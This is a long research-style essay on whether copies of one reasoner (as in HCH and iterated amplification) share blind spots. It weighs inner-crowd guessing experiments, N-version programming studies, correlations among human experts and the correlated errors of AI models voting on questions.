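- In the **Mechanical Turk** picture, a worker called Bob, hired online, gets a question, thinks briefly and splits it however he likes. We trust the tree because Bob means well and reasons like a human.
- In the **Lookup Table** picture, a research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions for each and simple code for combining the answers. Nobody has to think while the tree is running.
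- In the **Overseer's Manual** picture, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely, tests it on people like Bob, and monitors how well he follows it.

Saunders thought Bob's good intentions weren't enough, because a large tree of Bobs might hand control to some unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. He argued that if HCH is safe, it is probably because somebody carefully designed how questions are split, as Alice's team does.

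Dai replied that this gives up one of the attractions of HCH, which was that the copies could use their own sense to deal with problems nobody had foreseen. If Bob only follows a manual, the researchers again have to notice every important problem in advance. Saunders agreed to some extent. He added that Bob could still understand a question with a typo, which a lookup table couldn't, and that the team could make the table more robust by including extra questions as sanity checks.

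One commenter compared the tree to a game of Chinese whispers, because each worker would understand words slightly differently and the errors would build up. Copies of one person largely avoid this, since they mean the same things by the same words.

Saunders's argument implies that removing a shared blind spot depends more on whoever writes the manual than on Hugh. If the manual told the copies to check every answer against the original question, they would catch the bat-and-ball error even if Hugh never thought of checking. But an oversight in the manual would affect every copy, just as one of Hugh's blind spots does.

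### Two blind spots

Suppose Hugh has a device for finding leaking pipes. It beeps at 90% of walls that have a leak and at 10% of walls that don't, and only 1 wall in 50 has one. The device beeps. In a hurry, Hugh says that there is a 90% chance of a leak, because he has neglected the base rate, meaning how common leaks are in the first place. A tree could split the problem by imagining 1,000 walls:

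| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the 1,000 walls have a leak? | 20 |
| How many of those make the device beep? | 18 |
| How many of the other 980 make it beep? | 98 |
| What share of the beeps come from leaks? | 18 out of 116, or about 16% |

Hugh can answer every one of these questions, so splitting exposes his mistake if someone asks how many walls have a leak. But neglecting the base rate means failing to ask that. If haste was the only cause, a copy with a whole day might think of it. That isn't dependable, because in Raoelison and De Neys's experiment with the bat-and-ball problem, people's considered answers mostly stayed as wrong as their hunches. The rule "First ask how common it is" would be more dependable, but one Hugh with that rule and a pencil would then do as well as the tree.

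A moisture meter measures how well a wall conducts electricity, which salt in old plaster can increase just as water does. Suppose Hugh believes that his meter measures water, and he wants to know whether his house is damp. His copies take readings in the kitchen, the bathroom and the hall. Salt makes all three readings high, so all three copies report damp. Splitting their questions further doesn't help. One copy reads the number correctly, another correctly says that it is above the limit, and whoever combines their answers concludes that the wall is wet. The top copy then sees what looks like three pieces of evidence, although all three reports depend on the same false premise.

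Whether splitting the question helps depends on what Hugh already knows. If he once learned that salt can raise the meter's reading but didn't think of it, a copy asked "What else could raise the reading?" may remember. If he never learned it, no subquestion will make a copy remember it, so some copy has to look it up, and a copy who is sure that the meter measures water has no reason to look.

These arguments don't rest on experiments. Christiano pointed out that people can carry out meta-execution by hand, and he tried it in a programming project. The project made him more optimistic about the idea but left him unsure whether it was practical for programming, and it didn't test for blind spots. In the exchange that MIRI published, he suggested that he and Yudkowsky look for simple tasks on which they expected different results, and then run the tests.

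A test of whether splitting removes a blind spot could use problems that people reliably get wrong. One group would answer each problem whole, another would split it into smaller questions, and the experimenter would compare how many errors each group made. The people who do the splitting would have to share the blind spot, because the three simple questions about the bat and the ball are easy to write only for someone who already suspects that 10 cents is wrong.

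## Experiments that ask one person the same question more than once

Psychologists have asked one person the same question twice and averaged the answers, which is a substitute for asking two copies of that person. They call the repeated answers an inner crowd. If all of a person's errors are slips, a second answer from them should help as much as one from an equally good second person, but if all the errors are blind spots, averaging won't help because the second answer will be much like the first.

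### Eight questions, asked twice

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States (about 30%). Then, without warning, they asked everyone for a second, different guess at each question. They asked 255 people immediately and the other 173 three weeks later. The second guesses were worse than the first, so people probably hadn't looked up the answers in between. But the average of a person's two guesses was better than either guess alone.

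Vul and Pashler also calculated that averaging two guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.11 different people if the second guess came immediately, and from 1.32 people if it came three weeks later.

Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, wrote out the mathematics for converting one person's repeated guesses into an equivalent number of people. The average of T different people's answers has an expected squared error of V/T + B, where V is the variance of people's answers and B is the squared error of the whole crowd's average. The equivalent number of people is the T that gives the same error as one person's averaged answers. Adding a second person removes V/2 from the error. A second guess from the same person that brings the total to 1.11 people removes V × (1 − 1/1.11), about a fifth as much. One that brings it to 1.32 people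 removes nearly half as much.

Hourihan and Benjamin (2010) repeated the immediate version and found a smaller gain. Banker and McCoy also found a smaller gain, but their study was never published and the result could have been due to chance. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues then ran a larger, preregistered replication with psychology students in Leuven (*Measuring the crowd within again*, 2014). The errors below are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

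| Study | Delay | People | Error of first guess | Error of average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 255 | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | 3 weeks | 173 | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin | None | 170 | 502 | 484 | 4% |
| Banker and McCoy | None | 201 | 463 | 452 | 2% |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 471 | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | 3 weeks | 140 | 517 | 467 | 10% |

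The replication also found the basic effect, but the benefit of waiting is less clear. The delay doubled the improvement over the first guess in the original experiment but made almost no difference to it in the replication. In the replication, the delay did increase the improvement over the *second* guess, which it hadn't clearly done in the original. The two groups in Leuven also weren't strictly comparable, because the students in the delayed group answered online instead of in a laboratory and their first guesses were already more accurate.

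*Decision System Engineering* (2026), which catalogues ways to manage bias and noise in decisions, still uses 1.11 and 1.32 as its figures for repeated guesses. The 1.11 figure looks fairly reliable, since Rauhut and Lorenz got 1.1 with different questions. The 1.32 figure depends on how much the delay between guesses helps.

### Telling people that they were wrong

If a second answer helps only when it differs from the first, researchers could try to make it differ without waiting three weeks. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) tested a method for this called dialectical bootstrapping. In the study, 101 students in Basel dated 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. Fifty of them then saw their first answers again and were told to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and answer again.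 The other 51 answered a second time without these instructions. First answers were off by about 131 years.

| What the first answer is averaged with | Reduction in error | How often the two answers fall on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated answer | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person's answer after the instruction | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's first answer | 7.1% | 17.6% |

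By this measure, people who argue with themselves get slightly more than half the benefit of asking someone else. About a quarter of the students who received the instruction became less accurate.

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the instruction had added nothing. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's *median* improvement across the 40 questions. If averaging improves a student's answers to two questions out of five, and the student gave the same date twice for the other three, the median improvement is zero even though the student has become more accurate. Students who answered again without the instruction repeated their first date 20% of the time, and more than half of them had a median improvement of exactly zero. Students who had the instruction repeated their first date 1% of the time.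 White and Antonakis instead compared the median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They accepted that people don't need the instruction to benefit from an inner crowd, that the passage of time may be enough, and that the advantage of this instruction depends on the measure. But they saw nothing wrong with a measure that reflects people's reluctance to change their minds, since the instruction was meant to overcome that reluctance. They also pointed out that two variants of their measure gave the same result, but this is a weak defence because both variants also take the median of the differences. White and Antonakis seem to have the stronger argument, at least about these data.

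Neither study can show whether the instruction works better than a delay, because Vul and Pashler tested a delay without the instruction, and Herzog and Hertwig tested the instruction without a delay. Herzog and Hertwig's two groups also differed in more than the instruction, since only the students who received it saw their first answers again.

Later experiments haven't strengthened the case for the instruction much. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people online to estimate quantities such as the brain weight and gestation period of ten animals. Before answering again, some people received Herzog and Hertwig's instruction, some estimated the same quantity for two similar animals, and some received no special instruction. Estimating for similar animals reduced errors most, by 3% to 4%, but Herzog and Hertwig's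 instruction did best when the analysis excluded the fifth of participants who gained most and the fifth who gained least. Averaging a person's first answer with another person's first answer gave a better estimate than averaging it with their own second answer in about 50% of comparisons, and a worse one in about 43%.

Gomilsek and colleagues also asked participants for a range around each estimate that would contain the truth 90% of the time. Most people were far too confident. The ranges contained the truth about a third of the time, and hardly more often on the second attempt, when people were asked to reconsider.

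Another approach is to ask people to give their second answer as someone they often disagree with would. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports three preregistered studies of this method. It gave no consistent benefit overall, but it helped on the hardest questions, where first guesses tend to be furthest from the truth.

Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic suggests why. Averaging the two answers improves on the first if the second is closer to the truth on the same side, or less than three times as far from it on the other side. If the event happened in 1800 and you first say 1850, any second answer between 1650 and 1850 will help. If you first say 1810, the second answer has to be between 1770 and 1810. A deliberately different answer is therefore likely to help when you are badly wrong, but not when you are nearly right. You may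 not know which is the case, and you probably don't if you have a blind spot on the question.

### How many people an unlimited inner crowd is worth

Rauhut and Lorenz asked 144 participants from ETH Zürich questions about Switzerland and had them answer each question five times in a row. Each of the six questions went to 48 people, who earned money for every answer that came close. The researchers then fitted a curve to the errors and extended it to an unlimited number of answers. They estimated that averaging unlimited answers from one person would be as accurate as averaging single answers from 1.28 people.

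On a logarithmic scale, where an answer twice the true value counts as the same size of error as an answer half the true value, one answer had an average squared error of about 4.0. Averaging unlimited answers from the same person would reduce this to about 3.1, while averaging unlimited answers from different people would reduce it to about 0.02. Most of each person's error was therefore repeated every time they answered, but other people erred in other directions.

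The results varied a lot by question. Unlimited answers from one person were worth one answer each from 2.7 people on Switzerland's population density and 2.2 on the length of its border with Italy, but barely more than one on the number of murders. On the number of registered rapes, averaging more answers made people less accurate. Averaging more independent draws from a fixed set of possible answers can't have that effect, so people must have been doing something else, such as convincing themselves that their first answer was right or making increasingly wild guesses.

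A much larger set of guesses comes from Holland Casino, a Dutch chain that in 2013, 2014 and 2015 offered visitors a €100,000 prize for guessing how many small objects were in a transparent container. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses. Each year, about 60,000 people guessed more than once. Averaging a person's first two guesses cut the squared error of the first (again on a logarithmic scale) by 14% to 21%, whereas averaging the first guesses of two different people would have cut it by nearly half.

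Averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging single guesses from between 1.59 and 2.06 people, depending on the year and the sample. Some of this benefit came from learning, since players' later guesses were better than their earlier ones. When van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each person's guesses to remove that effect, the figure fell to between 1.46 and 1.57.

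They split each error into a part that everyone shares, a part that is personal and permanent, with variance τ² across people, and random noise with variance σ². Since only different people's guesses can average out the personal part, an unlimited inner crowd is worth

1 + σ²/τ²

people. This is the ceiling of 1/ρ on the effective number of votes in another form, if ρ is the correlation between one person's guesses. A value of 1.5 means that ρ is about 0.67 and that personal blind spots contribute twice as much variance as slips.

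A person's inner crowd may be worth nearly two people, but this exchange rate leaves out the error that everyone shares, which neither kind of crowd can remove, however large it is. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips. The crowd's average guess was 41,278, even using the geometric mean, which limits the effect of enormous guesses. That average was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

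Waiting helped more clearly here than in the laboratory. Two guesses a person made at the same moment had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging them cut the squared error by 16% to 18% compared with a typical single guess. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, averaging cut it by about 30%. The part of the correlation that fades with time halved about every eight days. Even with that part gone, averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be only as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.75 to 1.99 people. Players chose when to guess again and could talk to each other in the meantime, so something other than the delay may explain some of the benefit.

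### What happens when people get better at the task

Most of these people were guessing at things they knew little about, but Hugh would presumably be good at some of the questions in his tree. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, tested whether skill changes the value of an inner crowd. They showed people between 50 and 100 stars on a screen for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each person saw each of six quantities ten times, with the stars arranged differently each time. A second group did the same after 12 practice rounds in which they learned the right answers.

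The squared errors below are proportions of the true number, taken from the fitted curves.

| | One answer | Unlimited answers from one person | Unlimited answers from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | about 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| After practice | about 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

After practice, people gave nearly the same answer every time, and Fiechter and Kornell found good evidence that averaging one person's answers no longer helped. Averaging in other people's answers still helped a great deal. Judging from the curves, averaging an unlimited number of answers from one person would be about as accurate as averaging one answer each from about 2.2 people before practice, and from at most about 1.3 people after it.

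Twelve rounds of practice removed slips and left a smaller personal bias that averaging couldn't reduce. That much practice hardly makes anyone an expert, but if real expertise works the same way, copies of a skilled Hugh would correct fewer of his remaining errors than copies of an unskilled Hugh would. Practice also reduced error much more than unlimited repetition did, because it gave people the right answers, which they couldn't get by asking themselves again.

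### From repeated answers to copies

Someone who answers a question twice may remember their first answer, which a fresh copy of them would never have seen. This seems to matter, because Hourihan and Benjamin found that people with smaller working memories gained more from averaging their answers, as van Dolder and van den Assem note. Experiments that repeat a question immediately therefore probably understate the gain from averaging the answers of copies.

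A long delay has the opposite problem. Over several weeks people forget their first answer, but their mood and recent reading also change. Copies made at the same moment would share the same mood and recent reading, so they should be more independent than immediate repeats and less independent than repeats several weeks apart. In the casino data, the correlation was a little above 0.8 for guesses made together and about 0.5 for guesses made weeks apart, which gives ceilings of about 1.2 and 2 people. On questions like these, an unlimited number of Hughs would probably be worth between 1.2 and 2 people. This assumes that copies vary as much as one person does between attempts, since copies that didn't vary at all would be worth exactly one person.

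The range may not apply to other kinds of question. Nearly all the experiments ask for a number, so an answer that is too high can cancel one that is too low. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* applies the method to face matching. In it, 113 people rated three times whether pairs of photographs showed the same face, and averaging each person's ratings improved their accuracy. But ratings are still easier to average than plans or arguments.

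Van Dolder and van den Assem expect inner crowds to do even worse compared with groups of different people in most real situations. Everyone at the casino saw the same container, but people elsewhere also differ in what they know, so they make more personal errors that a varied group can cancel. They think inner crowds can be useful when only one person can make an informed estimate, as in strictly personal matters. Some questions in HCH are like that, such as how much Hugh would value a shorter commute.

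The experiments also give little evidence about splitting a question into parts, since people usually answered the whole question each time. Estimating two similar animals first is a mild exception. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* is more relevant, because it studied groups that discussed estimation questions in chatrooms and sometimes broke them into parts. When people used the same method alone and in groups, splitting gave an advantage only in groups. This suggests that splitting works better with different people than with one person, but someone working alone has to do each part with the other parts in mind, and copies in a tree would not have to.

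## How independent different experts are in practice

At the Dutch casino, unlimited guesses from one person were at most about as useful as one guess each from two people, so replacing copies of Hugh with different people should help a lot. But most of the comparisons so far have used experts whose errors are unrelated. Real experts share teachers, data and intellectual fashions, which can lead them to make the same errors. That would reduce their advantage over the copies, but it isn't yet clear by how much.

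### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Some of the best evidence comes from software, because you can run a program a million times and check every answer. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs to the same specification, and a system runs them all and uses the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978.

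The idea came from hardware, where engineers can run three copies of a component and take the majority output, because parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't automatically carry over to software, which fails because of design faults. Three copies of one program all contain the same faults, so engineers wanted three different programs and hoped they would fail independently.

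Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, work out which of 15 conditions held and decide whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results for every input. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other, but they could use any reference books.

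Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them too.

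You can calculate from the published counts how often small groups picked at random from the 27 programs would have failed. The figures are failures per million inputs.

| Programs | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program | 702 | 702 |
| Programs by different people | 13 | 37 |
| Same failure rates, but independent | 0.4 | 1 |

Using three programs written by different programmers, instead of three copies of one program, would have removed about 95% of the failures. The number remaining would still have been more than 30 times what we would expect if the programs failed independently.

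The error correlation behind these figures is only about 0.02. The chance that two programs both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is that correlation and p is now the chance that one program *fails*. When p is 0.0007, p² is so small that the second term accounts for nearly all of the joint failures. A correlation that would hardly matter on a panel of people who are wrong a third of the time can therefore greatly raise the failure rate of a system that is supposed to almost never fail.

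Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program tended to be careless mistakes, such as typing the wrong letter in a list of coordinates. The shared ones tended to be things the programmers hadn't considered. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

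Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. When asked which parts of the job were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

A program that makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input is a good model of a Hugh who has blind spots but never slips. The experiment is a poor guide to a whole tree of copies, though, because every programmer did the entire job and worked from a specification that people had already corrected in an earlier project. In a tree, the specification is the subquestion the copy above wrote, and if that question is badly put, a panel of different experts may all answer the wrong question.

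### The argument over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process". They thought the programs had too little testing and the problem was too small to allow much variety. They pointed to a UCLA study in which pairs of programmers wrote six flight-control programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

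In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in completely different parts of the code. The UCLA study didn't report whether its programs failed together more often than expected by chance. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification did.

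A follow-up led by NASA is harder to dismiss, partly because one of the critics, John Kelly, was among the researchers. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. The researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On average, a single program failed on 0.6% of inputs and a majority of three on 0.02%.

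So Knight and Leveson seem to have been right about independence. The critics had reason to defend voting, since it cut failures about 30-fold in the NASA experiment and nearly 20-fold in the original one. But Knight and Leveson had objected to relying on voting for extreme reliability, and had never called it useless. American regulators, for example, wanted critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

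### Questions that are hard for everyone

Why would people who never spoke to each other fail on the same inputs? Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985) gives a simple answer, which is that some inputs are harder than others for programmers in general. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If you pick two programmers at random and they work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

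average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. The variance can't be negative, so separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones would whenever difficulty varies at all. The same mathematics explains why the errors of Hugh's copies are correlated, except that difficulty here means difficulty for a whole population instead of for one person.

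Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a tenth of programmers' programs fail on each hard input, and that none fail on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and two copies of it both fail equally often. Programs by two different programmers both fail on 1 input in 10,000, and two programs that failed independently would both fail on 1 in a million. In this example, programs by different people both fail a tenth as often as copies do, but a hundred times as often as independent programs would.

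Eckhardt and Lee's model is of teams with a free hand, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, and any variety among their programs arises naturally. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if somebody in charge makes the teams use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

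(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs will fail together less often than if they failed independently.

For example, surveyors who use moisture meters may go wrong on salty walls, while surveyors who look for stains may go wrong on freshly painted ones. If those are their only errors and no freshly painted wall is salty, one surveyor of each kind will never both be wrong about the same wall, but two surveyors with meters sometimes will. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the result to hardware and called doing better than independence "theoretically possible".

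Combining methods with different weak points is much harder in practice, because you have to know which methods those are. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that work as long as any one version does. For a majority vote of three, every simple rule seemed to rely on conditions nobody can check in practice.

Their result is about methods, so one person using two methods might also benefit. Half of the Hughs could use the meter and half could look for stains. But *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared the two on a task of estimating correlations, and adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than adding methods for one expert. This fits the idea that people have blind spots that persist when they change methods.

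### Experts who look at the same evidence

Unlike programs, which either work or fail, experts often give estimates. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how many independent experts a group of dependent experts is worth if their errors follow a normal distribution. When every pair has the same error correlation, this number is the effective number of votes. They called the resulting limits "remarkably low".

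How correlated are real experts? Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected figures from earlier studies:

| Field | Correlation between experts |
|---|---|
| Sports forecasting | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Economic modelling | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Medicine | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| *Time* magazine staff forecasting its advertising pages | 0.60 |

If the errors of the 13 people at *Time* were correlated at 0.60, together they would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. But Broomell and Budescu analyse correlations between *opinions*, which can be high because the experts are right.

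Broomell and Budescu examined how much two experts must agree if both are accurate. If each expert's estimates have a correlation of v with the truth, the correlation between the two experts' estimates must be at least 2v² − 1. For v = 0.9 this minimum is 0.62, so very accurate experts have to agree to some extent. For v = 0.7 it is slightly below zero, so moderately accurate experts needn't agree at all.

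They explain the rest of the agreement by modeling an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of clues plus random noise. For example, two surveyors might judge damp from a meter reading and the size of a stain. One gives the reading two thirds of the weight and the stain one third, and the other does the reverse. If the two clues have a correlation of 0.5 and the noise adds a ninth to the variance of each opinion, the surveyors' opinions have a correlation of 0.84. If they weighed the clues identically, the correlation would be 0.90. If each looked at a different single clue, it would still be 0.45, because the clues themselves are correlated.

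In most of the cases Broomell and Budescu examined, the correlation between the clues affected agreement between experts more than how similarly the experts weighed them. They tested their model on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts in four groups, who rated 40 players from a few statistics without seeing the players' names. The average correlation between experts ranged from 0.61 in the group with the least related statistics to 0.88 in the group with the most closely related ones. The model's predictions for the four groups were off by at most 0.08.

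These figures also allow a rough estimate of how far the experts' errors were related. If r is the correlation between two equally accurate experts, the correlation that remains once you hold the truth fixed is

(r − v²) ÷ (1 − v²)

The baseball experts' average accuracy was v = 0.66, so the remaining correlation was between about 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the group. At 0.3, no number of such experts would be worth more than about 3.3 independent ones, and at 0.8 the limit would be 1.25. Real experts' errors may be less correlated, because they often have private information that these people lacked.

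For a tree of copies, this suggests that who answers a question may matter less than which sources they use. Ten copies of Hugh who each examine a different, unrelated source could give less correlated answers than ten experts who all read the same report. But judges in the model are right on average, so it leaves out shared false beliefs, such as Hugh's idea that his meter measures water.

### Decision theorists and the two boxes

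Wei Dai has challenged supporters of HCH with an example in which experts may share a blind spot. Dai asks why HCH should be a good model for AI to imitate if human reasoning is so unreliable that most professional decision theorists apparently give the wrong answer to a famous problem in their own field.

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

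Dai was right about the majority. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks down a large survey of philosophers by specialism, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Philosophers as a whole were much more divided. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who gave a view favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

It's less clear that the majority is wrong. The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains. Those who would take one box reply that people like them nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, and a visitor in the dialogue *Newcomb University* makes much the same point to a causal decision theorist called Causey.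 Defenders of taking both boxes answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. The forum post calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", but they have thought about the problem more than almost anyone.

If we leave out respondents who chose neither one box nor two in Newcomb's problem, a majority of eleven randomly chosen decision theorists would favour one box only about 2% of the time, compared with about 35% for eleven philosophers from all fields. If one box is right, the more varied panel would therefore do better, though it would still usually be wrong. If two boxes is right, the decision theorists would be right about 98% of the time, and including other philosophers would make the panel less reliable. Because there is no agreed answer, we can't use the survey to determine which panel is more reliable or to measure how correlated the experts' errors are.

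Dai's example therefore counts against relying on a community of experts as well as against HCH. A single Hugh might even do better than the experts if he is in the minority and the minority is right. But with experts, you can at least see that about one in five disagrees and ask why. If Hugh is convinced that he should take both boxes, his copies will probably all say so. One of them could look up the case for taking only one box, but Hugh would still be the one judging it.

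## How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models can be tested on thousands of questions with known answers, whereas nobody can settle whether most decision theorists are wrong about Newcomb's problem. The models' errors also bear directly on HCH, because anyone who builds a version of it will use a model for the copies. In iterated amplification, the model X learns to imitate a person who had help from earlier versions of X, and it answers nearly all the subquestions. Its answers can therefore reflect the person's blind spots as well as some of the model's own.

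Models are easier to study than people. You can copy one exactly and ask it the same question thirty times, without any copy having access to the others' answers. The copies differ only in the random choices they make as they generate text, and a setting called temperature controls how random those choices are. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so its copies give nearly identical answers and a panel of any size provides about as much information as a single copy.

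### Thirty answers from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič ran 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies, at a temperature of 0.4. The error correlation between copies of a model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average was 0.78, which limits a panel of copies to about 1.3 effective votes. Increasing the number of copies from two to 30 raised the accuracy of the most common answer by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

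The copies did sometimes disagree. On a set of school word problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, but at least one copy in thirty was right on 54% of the problems. A vote can't use those extra right answers when more copies agree on a wrong one. For questions with two possible answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that even an unlimited number of copies can gain no more than

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

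from voting, where p is the accuracy of one copy. If a model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.78, this comes to 7 percentage points. All their results stayed within the limit, and the gains averaged only 11% to 21% of it, depending on the set of questions.

Most of the models had to state their answer before explaining it, but two worked through the problem first regardless of the instructions. Using thirty copies raised those two models' scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the others gained or lost at most 1 point. This is probably because reasoning can go wrong in many places, and errors in different places usually lead to different answers, whereas sound reasoning keeps leading to the same one. When errors are scattered like this, sampling one model repeatedly is worthwhile, which is also why a large panel of Hughs can get a long multiplication right.

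Raising the temperature doesn't have the same effect. For one model, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered ρ and made it more likely that at least one copy was right, but the vote was no more accurate because the extra answers were spread across various wrong ones.

Averaging helped little with numerical estimates. Ten of the models answered Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. About 87% of their squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was bias shared by all copies of a model on a given question, so averaging any number of copies could remove at most 13%. At the Dutch casino, averaging two guesses from one person removed 14% to 21%. The questions were very different, but this suggests that the answers from copies of a model may vary less than one person's repeated guesses.

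*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) found even less variety when models only had to approve or reject something. The study collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7. Letting three samples from the same model vote was hardly better than using one.

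Since the copies in a tree mostly answer different questions, it also matters whether errors on different questions tend to occur together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern within one model when each answer was an independent draw. A pattern did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Such clustering can be good or bad, depending on the tree. If every part has to be right, errors that occur together ruin fewer trees than the same number spread out. The test can't detect blind spots, because a model that always gets two questions wrong shows no variation from run to run.

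### Nine models, about two votes

Models from different companies ought to share fewer errors than copies of one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The main task was to read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, does "The roof used to leak" follow from "Workmen repaired the roof last week"? A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as the right one. Each model judged 1,000 pairs, then 1,000 more from another collection, and answered 1,000 questions about which of two explanations is more likely. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses and the right choice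 is fixed in advance.

| Task | Error correlation ρ | Effective votes | Nine models voting | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better response | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

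On the main task, all nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent.

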